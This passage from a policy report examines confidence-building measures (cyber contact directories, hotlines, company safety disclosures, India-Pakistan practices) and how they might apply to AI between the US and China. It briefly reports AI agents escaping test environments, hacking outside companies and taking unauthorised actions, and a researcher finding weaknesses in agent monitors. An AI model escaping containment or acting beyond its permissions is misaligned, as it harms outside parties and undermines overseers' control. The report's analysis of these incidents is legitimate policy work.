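The directory opened in May 2024 with contacts from 92 states. By October 2025 more than 120 had joined, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). Most states name both a diplomat and a technical specialist. An official with a question about an incident looks up the right person, then calls or emails them outside the directory, describes what happened and suggests a secure channel. That person answers or says when to expect an answer.

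In two tests in 2024, 60 to 70% of the listed contacts replied. More than a third of UN members may still have no contact listed. If so, and if the same share of contacts replied today, a state trying to reach a randomly chosen member would succeed about 40% of the time. The UN held the first full exercise in March 2025, in which officials across different time zones responded to a simulated incident.

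The working group also agreed on eight global measures, the first of which is the directory. The others mostly encourage dialogue, training and exchanges of policy. States would not accept some other proposals, according to UNIDIR's history of the talks. A few states proposed more openness about cyber capabilities, but no others took this up. Some openly opposed a common glossary, and some, including China and the United States, were wary of giving private companies their own contact points.

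A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, replaced the temporary groups in 2026. It will hold an annual plenary and a review conference every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. At the first plenary, in July 2026, Russia called for binding agreements, an improved directory and cyber exercises under UN auspices, as the Russian association NAIIS reports in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

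Smaller states were more concerned with making the existing channels work. Vanuatu's delegate said the same few officials often had to run all of them, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Argentina's delegate argued that test messages were not enough, because states also had to trust the directory enough to use it when it mattered. The mechanism's two specialist groups are due to first meet on 7 December 2026.

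### The hotline between Washington and Moscow

The United States and Russia had set up a more direct arrangement in June 2013. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical information, their nuclear risk reduction centres would carry urgent questions about incidents, and a telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. A joint working group was to develop further measures. That cooperation broke down after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but the nuclear centres kept running.

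On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the White House used the link between the nuclear centres to warn Moscow against interfering. Russian military hackers had already stolen Democratic Party emails, and WikiLeaks had been publishing them since July. Washington had publicly accused Russia on 7 October, so the message can't have surprised Moscow.

It is hard to show that the warning had any effect. American officials found no sign that hackers had changed votes, but nobody knows whether Russia had planned to try. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated the interference, found that Russian military intelligence sent malicious emails to more than 120 accounts of Florida election officials in November 2016. The hotline carried the message as intended, but hotlines work best against misunderstandings, and Russia had interfered on purpose.

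### The 2015 pledge on commercial theft

At a summit in September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack, or knowingly support hacking, to steal trade secrets for its own companies. They also set up a regular dialogue and a hotline on cybercrime. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with such theft, and it was threatening sanctions in the weeks before the summit.

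Hacking from China did fall, but the decline began before the pledge. The American security company FireEye studied 262 intrusions by 72 groups it linked to China. It reported in June 2016 that successful break-ins had been falling since mid-2014. FireEye suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect. Thirteen Chinese groups were still breaking into companies' networks in the months after the pledge.

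The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing data from companies in at least a dozen countries, and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security. The Chinese government denied the accusation. The pledge may have prolonged a lull that had other causes, but there is little evidence that it did more.

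The wording made violations hard to prove because it depended on motive. Stealing an aircraft design would break the promise if the aim was to help a Chinese manufacturer, but not if it was to help the Chinese air force. A pledge against stealing model weights for commercial gain would have the same flaw, since a company and an army could both use the stolen model.

### Contacts without restraint

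Cyber measures have given officials people to call and some practice in calling them. They have also helped states understand each other's vocabulary, though less than the OSCE first hoped. The OSCE's online glossary, which Serbia runs, lists each country's own definitions side by side. Under the 2013 measure, the states aimed to agree on a single glossary in the longer term, but they have dropped that aim because the definitions reflect political disagreements.

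The measures have not stopped governments from launching cyberattacks. In June 2017, 15 months after the OSCE adopted its second set, Russian military hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by an American estimate. Meyer writes in *Global Cyber Security* (2026) that new technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced efforts to agree on norms for cyberspace.

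The measures also do not establish who carried out an attack. The United States and Britain did not publicly blame Russia for NotPetya until February 2018. Attackers can borrow another group's code, leave clues in a foreign language or work through someone else's servers. A contact directory lets the victim ask the suspected government for an explanation, but that government can deny responsibility. Several states also objected to using the UN directory to judge anyone's conduct.

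Private companies run most of the networks that hackers attack and are often the first to notice an attack, but they play only a small part in cyber confidence-building. The OSCE's working group rarely invites them. At the UN, some governments objected to admitting certain non-governmental participants in 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

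### Design rules for AI

States have most reliably carried out cyber measures that require a specific action. Anyone running a contact network can see whether a state has named a contact or answered a test message, but not whether it has "exchanged views" sufficiently. An AI measure should therefore require actions within a set period, such as naming a technical and a political contact by March and answering two unannounced tests a year. UNIDIR (2023) advises directory managers to ask states regularly for updates, because contact details go out of date.

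A few measures that support one another are more useful than a long list. The OSCE's contacts, secure network, message templates and consultation procedure form a single system for handling an incident. The OSCE stopped adding measures in 2017 and invited states to take responsibility for existing ones. By late 2025, states had done so for at least 11 of the 16. Washington and Beijing could similarly give one agency on each side responsibility for each part of their AI incident channel.

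Governments can begin confidence-building before they agree on definitions. The United States grades cyber incidents from 0 to 5, and China uses four grades. For AI, each government could keep its own scale, and the two could publish a table matching the grades. The table could include examples, such as an agent that leaves a test but reaches no outside computers, or one that enters a foreign hospital's network. Each government would then know how seriously the other took an incident without settling what "loss of control" means.

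AI developers need a role from the start, since their governments depend on them for the facts. Companies' published safety reports come too late to provide those facts. Each government could keep its own list of people on call at its frontier developers and include those people in exercises, without giving their names to the other side.

The trouble with the 2015 pledge is another reason to prefer promises about visible acts, such as not releasing certain model weights, over promises that depend on motive.

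### Why AI may be easier than cyber

AI's largest inputs are physical. A few skilled people with ordinary computers can write a hacking tool, whereas a frontier training run may need 100,000 advanced chips and enough electricity to run them. Governments can declare their computing power and give notice of large training runs, and rivals can check these declarations at least roughly. States have found nothing comparable to declare in cyber affairs. Shoker and colleagues write that export controls on hardware can limit the spread of large language models but not stop it.

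This advantage is greatest before a model is finished. One or two servers with eight chips each can run some of the largest open-weight models and could fit in any office building. Once the weights are public or stolen, the model is nearly as hard to track as malware. At the July 2026 UN meeting, several states warned that AI speeds up the search for software flaws and makes attacks possible for people with fewer resources. Using a downloaded model this way does not require a large data centre.

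Physical inputs also show capacity but not purpose, so declarations and notices are most useful during the development of frontier models. Once a model is in use, governments will depend more on the contacts, message formats and exercises they have developed for cyber incidents.

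## What AI companies disclose and whether rival governments can rely on it

AI developers publish more than any government does about what their models can do and how carefully they are tested. A rival can't learn this by counting a country's chips, which gives only a rough idea of how much AI the country could train. Developers write mainly for customers, regulators and journalists, but foreign officials can read the same documents, which is why Shoker and colleagues included the system cards that developers publish among their confidence-building measures in 2023.

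### What a foreign analyst can check

Suppose an American developer reports in a system card that its new model gives a novice no real help in making a pathogen, and describes the tests behind that conclusion. A Chinese analyst who believed the report would learn that the model is less dangerous than it might have been and that the developer tested for that danger. Many developers also publish a *safety framework*, which states which dangers they will test for and what they will do if a model reaches a certain level of ability. The analyst can later compare the company's conduct with its framework.

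How much the analyst can check depends on whether the developer has published the model's weights.

| Subject of the report | If the model is closed | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Ordinary tasks, if the analyst can get a customer's access | Almost any ability, with enough chips and skill |
| Tests | Whether the description makes sense | Whether the same test gives the same score |
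| Safeguards | Only those that customers encounter | How easily retraining removes them |
| Incidents | Those with outside victims or witnesses | The same |
| Plans | Later releases, compared with the plan | The same |

Some company disclosures are believable even though nobody can check them, because a company is unlikely to invent a story that hurts it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had left supposedly secure test environments and hacked into other companies. Members of Congress then demanded urgent action, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. But OpenAI may have had little choice about admitting its part, because Hugging Face already knew that someone had attacked it. Disclosing an accident with no outside victim would be better evidence of a company's candour.

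### What American and Chinese developers publish

The leading American developers usually publish a system card with each major model and keep a safety framework on their websites. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

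Chinese developers publish much less about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results published at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

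The count probably makes Chinese developers look worse than they are now, because it includes years when few developers anywhere published safety results. Companies may also have tested models without publishing the results. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required many companies to file a safety assessment with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the public. The Chinese government may therefore have a good deal of safety information that the US government cannot see.

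The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine American, Chinese and European developers on the same scale. Anthropic came first in July with 2.66 points, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). One of these three earned a B+ for sharing information and the other two earned a B-, while none of the other six scored above a D+. Nationality explains only part of the gap, since the American company xAI failed overall, as did China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral.

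Seven outside reviewers based the grades largely on public documents and a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the survey. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would therefore get a poor grade, and a foreign official reading the index could not tell it from a careless one.

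### What the law requires and what a lie costs

California's SB 53 requires frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can change the framework, but must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

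The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable mistakes made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer for making a false statement or breaking its own published framework. But developers may black out passages of the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or the national security of the United States, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

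In the European Union, developers of the most powerful models, including Chinese companies that offer them there, must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or for answering its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission keeps most of what it receives confidential, so foreign governments see little of it.

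Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion could gain €100 million by hiding a bad test result and releasing its model on time. The largest European fine would be €300 million, so the expected fine would exceed the gain if the chance of exposure and a full fine were above one third. California's maximum fine for a single false statement is about 1% of the gain, so the fine alone would not deter the company even if exposure were certain.

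If exposed, the company would also lose customers and staff and perhaps face lawsuits, and the losses could easily exceed either fine. Much therefore depends on whether insiders speak up. Bommasani and colleagues recommended protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators as part of a "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

### Moonshot's filtered model

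On 24 October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had weakened the hacking skills of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding skills. The company wrote that it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

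Moonshot internally tested how well models find and exploit software flaws. K3.1 Pro scored 81%, a similar version without the filtering precautions scored 90.5%, and the previous model had scored 33%, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since the previous model.

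Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the statement appeared in a launch post for customers and software developers that mostly listed improved scores. Moonshot may also have been addressing the Chinese government, which a week earlier had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws.

Nobody outside Moonshot could check the scores until the company published the model's weights on 4 November. Since then, other governments have been able to test whether the model's hacking skills lag behind its other coding skills and how quickly retraining restores them. The second test matters more because criminals can retrain the model too. However, governments cannot repeat the comparison with the unfiltered version, which Moonshot has not published, and the weights do not include a list of what Moonshot removed.

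Removing the material is still a more serious precaution than teaching a model to refuse. When American and British government institutes tested the earlier Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to TechInformed. Moonshot also gave up some performance that security companies would have paid for. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 to test the model's improved hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Similar decisions by two competitors suggest that the concern in China is more than one company's publicity, though both may have been responding to the same official pressure.

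American officials could find the same announcement less comforting. By publishing the 90.5% score, Moonshot revealed that it had trained a model that was better at hacking than the one it released, and the Chinese government could ask for that version. Export controls would not prevent this, because they restrict only what leaves China. The announcement is therefore fairly good evidence that Moonshot does not want to arm criminals around the world, but almost no evidence about what Chinese spies can use.

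Distrust of Moonshot also affects how Americans read its statements. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused the company of distilling Anthropic's models. Four weeks after the launch, a House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) described China's open-weight releases as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and warned that Chinese models can behave in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. An official who holds both views will not be very reassured by a good test score.

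### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. According to Nolan (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training earlier in the year, but only after their agents had attacked outside systems or taken other unauthorised actions.

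Amodei was writing for American lawmakers. Most of the essay outlines a possible frontier AI law, and the delay serves to show that the company believes in its proposals. Amodei supports coordination with China on safety and welcomes the new incident channel, but also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The essay backs three bills on chip controls, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A Chinese official reading the essay would find both an offer of restraint and a call to restrict China's chip supply.

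That official could not check the delay from abroad. Even the next model's release date would not reveal it, because outsiders don't know the original schedule. Anthropic's *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with roughly the access of an employee, are best placed to check. They could confirm that no pretraining run took place, but Beijing would have to trust evaluators whom an American company had let in.

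It is also unclear how much the delay sets Anthropic back. Amodei calls the setback very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would be roughly a tenth to a quarter of that lead over China. But Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research goes on. Lifland thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect.

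Lifland gave the announcement less credit than a less prominent commitment in the same essay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland's model suggests that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Lifland would prefer a full pause in AI research and development, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

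A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described an earlier Anthropic call for a slowdown as part of a "safety narrative" that strengthens its market position, and pointed to the company's work for the American military and security agencies. A delay that substantially set back Anthropic's progress would be evidence against that reading, but outsiders cannot measure the setback. For now, a cautious Chinese official would probably conclude that Anthropic takes the risks seriously and still intends to stay ahead of China.

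### Models that stay inside the company

AI companies report mostly on the models they sell, but a rival government may worry more about the models they use internally to write code, run experiments and train the next generation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines what companies should disclose about these models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, usually every three months. The EU's AI code of practice requires developers to describe how they use a model, including to develop other models. Neither specifies which facts to include.

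The researchers propose specific questions about capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Companies would say, for example, whether their models work for seconds, hours or days without a person steering them, what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and how much internal computing goes to models that the public cannot use. They would also report test scores with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

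Answers to these questions could alarm a rival as easily as reassure it. Charnock and colleagues warn that news that a company has moved a large share of its computing power to internal use could push competitors to speed up their own automated research. They suggest publishing only summaries and giving the details confidentially to regulators and trusted outsiders. This would protect the company's secrets and help its own government, but a foreign government would see only the summary.

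Outsiders with enough access can find problems that a company's summary would miss. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and discovered several new weaknesses. Anthropic could have truthfully reported that it had a monitoring system without revealing those weaknesses.

### Secret work and government orders

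Company reports are unlikely to cover classified work. Anthropic has offered special versions of its models to American national security agencies since 2025, and the public system card for an ordinary model does not show what an agency's version will do. American politicians have the same worry about Chinese companies. The congressional report has an annex on Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, and the Chinese military's cyber force, as well as a classified annex.

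A government can also overrule a company's plans. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess it, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. That intervention made the release more cautious, but a government could also order a company to hurry, or to give the armed forces a model that the company would have withheld under its safety framework. China's intelligence law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A company can therefore keep its promises only if its government lets it.

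### Company reports and diplomatic assurances

Despite these gaps, company reports have an advantage over diplomatic assurances because a company that misleads California or the European Commission risks a fine, and dozens of its engineers may know the truth. A diplomat who misleads a rival about his country's AI models breaks no law at home and may even be rewarded. The Soviet officials who prepared the false biological declarations risked more by telling the truth than by lying.

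This argument works best for statements about specific facts, such as whether an incident happened or which tests a company ran. It barely applies to omissions, such as a classified project that a company leaves out of its public report. It also assumes that the authorities would punish a lie that served the national interest. California's attorney general does not answer to the president, but Chinese officials may doubt that this independence would matter in a national security case. The threat of a European fine should be more convincing to both Washington and Beijing, because neither controls the European Commission.

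Governments could use these penalties to make their messages more believable. If Washington notified Beijing about an escaped agent, it could attach the incident report that the developer had filed in California, with any secrets blacked out. The developer would face a penalty if that report were false. Beijing could attach a Chinese company's filing with its regulator, but American officials would first want to know whether and how China punishes companies for false filings.

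## Whether confidence-building measures reduce tension

Governments accept the burden of notices, visits and hotlines because they expect them to make conflict less likely. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Military CBMs* says these measures build trust, reduce tension and prevent escalation. The evidence for this is thin, considering how many such measures states have adopted since 1963.

### What would count as evidence

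Researchers could look for fewer dangerous incidents, shorter crises, lower military spending, or a change in what officials believe about the other side, but all four can mislead. A new channel for reporting incidents may raise the count, because each side starts telling the other about accidents it used to hide. A short crisis can also be severe. India and Pakistan fought for only four days in May 2025, but that crisis was far more violent than the one in 2001 and 2002, when they kept their armies mobilised against each other for about ten months without going to war. Military spending also depends on the economy and on other enemies.

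The most direct evidence that confidence-building measures reduce tension would be a change in what officials on each side believe about the other. Those beliefs are hard to study because governments usually keep the relevant documents secret for decades, and an official who says in an interview that he now trusts the other side may be defending a policy he negotiated.

Serious crises are also rare, so researchers have few to count. Suppose two rivals have one every six years on average, and a hotline would reduce that to one every nine years. Over 18 years, a researcher would expect two crises with the hotline and three without it. But even if the hotline had no effect, there would be a 42% chance of seeing two or fewer.

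### Why adopters look more peaceful

Studying many pairs of rivals provides a larger sample but introduces selection bias, because states choose when to adopt a measure, and some do so when relations are already improving. For example, Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear programmes to each other only after elected governments had replaced military ones, according to Krepon (1998) in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*.

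The table below shows invented data for 200 pairs of rival states over ten years, in which adopting a confidence-building measure has no effect on the risk of a crisis. With or without a measure, 10% of the pairs with improving relations have a crisis, as do 40% of those with worsening relations.

| Relations | Adopters | Adopters with a crisis | Non-adopters | Non-adopters with a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
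| Improving | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Worsening | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| All pairs | 100 | 16 (16%) | 100 | 34 (34%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the measure cuts the risk of a crisis by more than half. Comparing pairs within a row avoids this mistake, but the researcher has to know which relations were improving before the states signed, and signing is often the first visible evidence of improvement.

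Selection can also hide a real benefit. Suppose the measure halves the risk of a crisis, but 80 of the worsening pairs and only 20 of the improving pairs adopt it. The adopters would then have 17 crises and the non-adopters 16, so a useful measure would appear to do nothing.

Measures adopted just after a scare also tend to look more effective than they are. If two navies average ten dangerous encounters a year, have 18 in one bad year and then agree on rules, they will probably have about ten the next year even if every captain ignores the rules.

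A better test would compare incidents that a measure covers with similar incidents between the same two states that it doesn't cover. A general improvement in relations should reduce both kinds. If warships collided less often under new rules, but aircraft, which the rules didn't cover, had as many near misses as before, the rules would probably have helped reduce the collisions.

### Datasets, hotlines and experiments

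The largest dataset comes from the University of Tübingen in Germany. In *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues (2010) identified 303 treaties and international organisations that linked pairs of rival states between 1945 and 2006. For each of the 125 rivalries they covered, they recorded which agreements both states had joined in each year. They scored each agreement from 1 to 5 for how effective they expected it to be, on the theory that a commitment that requires more sacrifice is a more convincing signal. A single exchange of information scores 1, the 1972 naval agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union scores 3, and NATO scores 5.

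The score is an assumption about effectiveness, so it can't be evidence of it. The user's manual mentions two studies based on the data, both then under review, but gives no estimate of whether the measures prevented conflict. The selection problem would be most severe for estimating an effect from these data, because states usually merge parts of their defence policy only once they have largely stopped being rivals. Greece and Turkey are among the exceptions, since both belong to NATO but have come close to war several times since the 1970s.

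Bernauer and colleagues also define confidence-building measures very broadly, including arms control treaties and alliances, but leave out unpublished understandings. They count most agreements from the date of signature and do not record when states left them. Because they score the text of an agreement, their data show little about whether states complied with it. For example, the 1992 joint declaration in which India and Pakistan renounced chemical weapons scores a 2, although India disclosed in 1997 that it had a stockpile.

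The related *Defense Cooperation Agreement Dataset* covers 1,872 bilateral agreements from 1980 to 2010, such as those on joint exercises, officer exchanges and arms sales. *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements* examines agreements of this kind and finds that they produce more cooperation when the two partners have many ties to the same third countries. The study measures cooperation rather than reduced tension, and states that sell each other arms are seldom enemies, so the finding may not apply to rivals. If it does, it is discouraging for the United States and China, because their closest military partners are mostly different countries.

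Research on hotlines has done little more than list them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications* catalogues the links between nuclear-armed states but does not test whether they work. *Call me maybe*, a review by the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, found a clear theory of how hotlines should help, little empirical evidence that they do, and no test of their most important use, which is limiting or ending a nuclear war. Founders Pledge recommended paying for more rigorous studies before investing in sturdier equipment. Even good studies would have few cases to examine, since the nine nuclear-armed states form only 36 pairs, most of which are not rivals.

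Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides who receives a reassuring signal. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory games at Purdue, costlier signals were a better guide to which players were benign, but cooperation remained rare when trust was low. *The Price of Peace* (2020), by Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun, reports two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds after a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least, so the signal widened disagreement.

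Officials might react differently from members of the public, who don't receive intelligence briefings or run foreign policy. Keren Yarhi-Milo's book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) uses archives to reconstruct how British leaders judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Political leaders relied heavily on personal impressions of their counterparts, while intelligence agencies concentrated on military capabilities. Three historical cases cannot establish a general effect, but they suggest that a disclosure such as a list of tank numbers might influence an intelligence analyst but not a president.

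### Desjardins's critique and the replies

During the 1990s, governments and institutes promoted confidence-building measures for almost every troubled region. In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, Desjardins (1996) argued that these promoters had oversold the idea. She thought the measures take as much effort and negotiation as other ways of managing a rivalry and can fail just as easily, but yield far fewer substantial results. She also thought the promoters underestimated the obstacles to meaningful agreements and mostly ignored the political and military consequences.

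The European record gives this criticism some support. *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (Fisher 1998) links each stage of that record to an earlier political change. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis. The Helsinki measures followed West Germany's treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland and a four-power agreement on Berlin, which together calmed the dispute over Europe's postwar borders. The Vienna Document of 1990 followed Gorbachev's change of policy. Fisher concludes that nobody has clearly established that the measures helped to transform relations between the blocs. They may have changed perceptions, strengthened a change already under way, or hardly mattered.

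The order of events does not settle whether confidence-building measures reduce tension, because improved relations can lead to a measure that then helps the improvement last. Talks on nuclear missiles collapsed in late 1983, leaving the Stockholm negotiations as the only East-West arms control talks still running. Fisher gives West European leaders much of the credit for using these negotiations to save what remained of détente. For three years, the negotiations themselves may have been more useful than anything the participants had yet agreed on.

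Hughes (2024), in *Is security still the chiefest enemy?*, finds little sign that the European measures gave either bloc confidence in the other's benign intentions. One reason was that each side bargained for an advantage, which left transparency incomplete. Western governments complained in 1989, for instance, that Soviet units used special names during exercises, which made it harder for observers to identify the regiments taking part. The negotiators also gradually shifted their focus from what the other side intended to what its forces could do. The rules also did not keep up with new technology that changed how close a threat seemed.

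Krepon replies that such critics expect the wrong thing. He separates *conflict avoidance measures*, such as hotlines between local commanders, from confidence-building proper. Conflict avoidance takes little political will, because cautious leaders want to avoid an accidental war even with a state they detest. These measures work without reconciliation and do not produce it. True confidence-building requires leaders to take political risks over the disputes between them, as Egypt's President Anwar Sadat did when he travelled to Jerusalem in 1977.

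This is a fair defence of hotlines, but it abandons much of what the term "confidence-building" implies. It leaves only the modest claim that such measures prevent accidental wars, and the main evidence for that claim is the absence of such wars.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are a hard test because they have adopted many measures but continued to have crises. Their directors-general of military operations have a direct telephone line. In the early 1990s, the two countries agreed to announce exercises involving more than 10,000 troops and to keep combat aircraft away from the border. They later agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests.

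India and Pakistan's most regular confidence-building practice is the exchange of lists of nuclear sites. Under an agreement signed in 1988, each promises not to attack the other's nuclear installations and provides a list of its own every 1 January. They have exchanged lists every year since 1992, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026). The January 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). Each side reportedly left a uranium enrichment plant off its first list.

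India and Pakistan exchanged their lists of nuclear installations in January 2002, while both armies were mobilised, and again in 2026, less than eight months after the two countries had bombarded each other. So two governments can carry out a measure faithfully for decades without becoming less hostile. The lists might still stop a pilot from hitting a reactor by mistake, but that is a much narrower benefit than reducing tension.

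Friendlier gestures have been less successful. In February 1999, the prime ministers of India and Pakistan met in Lahore and promised new measures to reduce nuclear risks. By May, India had discovered Pakistani troops near Kargil, on its side of the line dividing Kashmir, and the two countries fought there until July. Krepon writes that Pakistan also postponed joint mountaineering, sailing races and an exchange of military bands planned in 1991. Its officials considered these gestures cosmetic and politically damaging, though civilian and military leaders in both countries still seemed to value confidence-building measures for avoiding conflict.

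The best evidence that military contacts work comes from February 2021, when the Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations spoke on their hotline and agreed to observe the ceasefire in Kashmir strictly. India counted more than 5,000 Pakistani violations in 2020 but only a handful in the rest of 2021. But the officers were probably carrying out a political decision already made by their governments. Officials had reportedly held secret talks beforehand, and India, which was facing Chinese troops in the Himalayas, had good reason to want a quiet western border. The hotline let the armies put the decision into effect quickly.

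In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The two countries had agreed to notify each other of missile tests, but the agreement covered only ballistic missiles. India publicly acknowledged the accident two days later, after Pakistan had announced it. Pakistan complained that India had not warned it immediately, but did not retaliate. Its restraint prevented a crisis after contacts between the two countries had failed to help.

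### The four-day conflict of May 2025

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck targets there on 7 May. Over the next few days the two countries exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls this the worst direct military violence between them since the Kargil war.

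Most of the older arrangements broke down. India suspended a 1960 treaty on sharing river water, and Pakistan responded by suspending the Simla Agreement of 1972, the basis for much of their later diplomacy. Shaukat, a commentator on the crisis, describes the DGMO hotline as the only confidence-building channel that kept working. On 10 May the two DGMOs used it to agree on a ceasefire. The ceasefire was broken within hours, according to *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* (Grare 2025), but then held.

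Accounts differ on how much the hotline contributed. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), a London think tank's study based on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts, places the call after a round of diplomacy that included the United States. Shaukat gives more weight to the direct line than to American pressure. General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff at the time, has said that Pakistan asked for a ceasefire and that India made it wait until Indian forces had achieved their objectives, according to Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026). Each account makes one of the parties look good, but if Chauhan is right, the hotline made a ceasefire easier to arrange without bringing one about before India was ready to stop.

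The conflict may have ended after four days for several other reasons. BASIC's *Restraint at risk* lists fear of nuclear war first, ahead of the limited confidence-building measures and lines of communication. It also finds that every crisis since 2019 has set a new and more dangerous threshold for the use of force. That trend is evidence that the measures have not lowered tension, unless the crises would have been even worse without them.

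Pakistan may not want to appear reassuring in a crisis. Husain Haqqani, a former Pakistani ambassador, told the BBC in *One year after India-Pakistan conflict, ceasefire holds* that the country's strategy has been to escalate quickly so that the danger of nuclear war brings in outside powers. A state that relies on this strategy has little use for measures that make those powers less alarmed.

A former Pakistani foreign secretary judged in *Indo-Pak CBMs* (Dawn, 2024), published ten months before the conflict, that many of the measures had reduced the risk of military confrontation but that the two countries had failed to build a lasting peace. The failure to build a lasting peace is easy to confirm. The measures may have reduced the risk of confrontation, but no comparison exists that could show that they did.

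India and Pakistan are still interested in contacts. Yousaf (2026) reports in *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue* that serving foreign ministry officials from both countries joined retired officers and politicians for talks in Colombo in June 2026. Sri Lankan media said the main aim was better communication in a crisis. International Crisis Group (2025), which studies how to prevent wars, wants such channels to stay open between crises so that the two sides could use them to clear up misunderstandings before either mobilises.

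### Which measures hold up between hostile states

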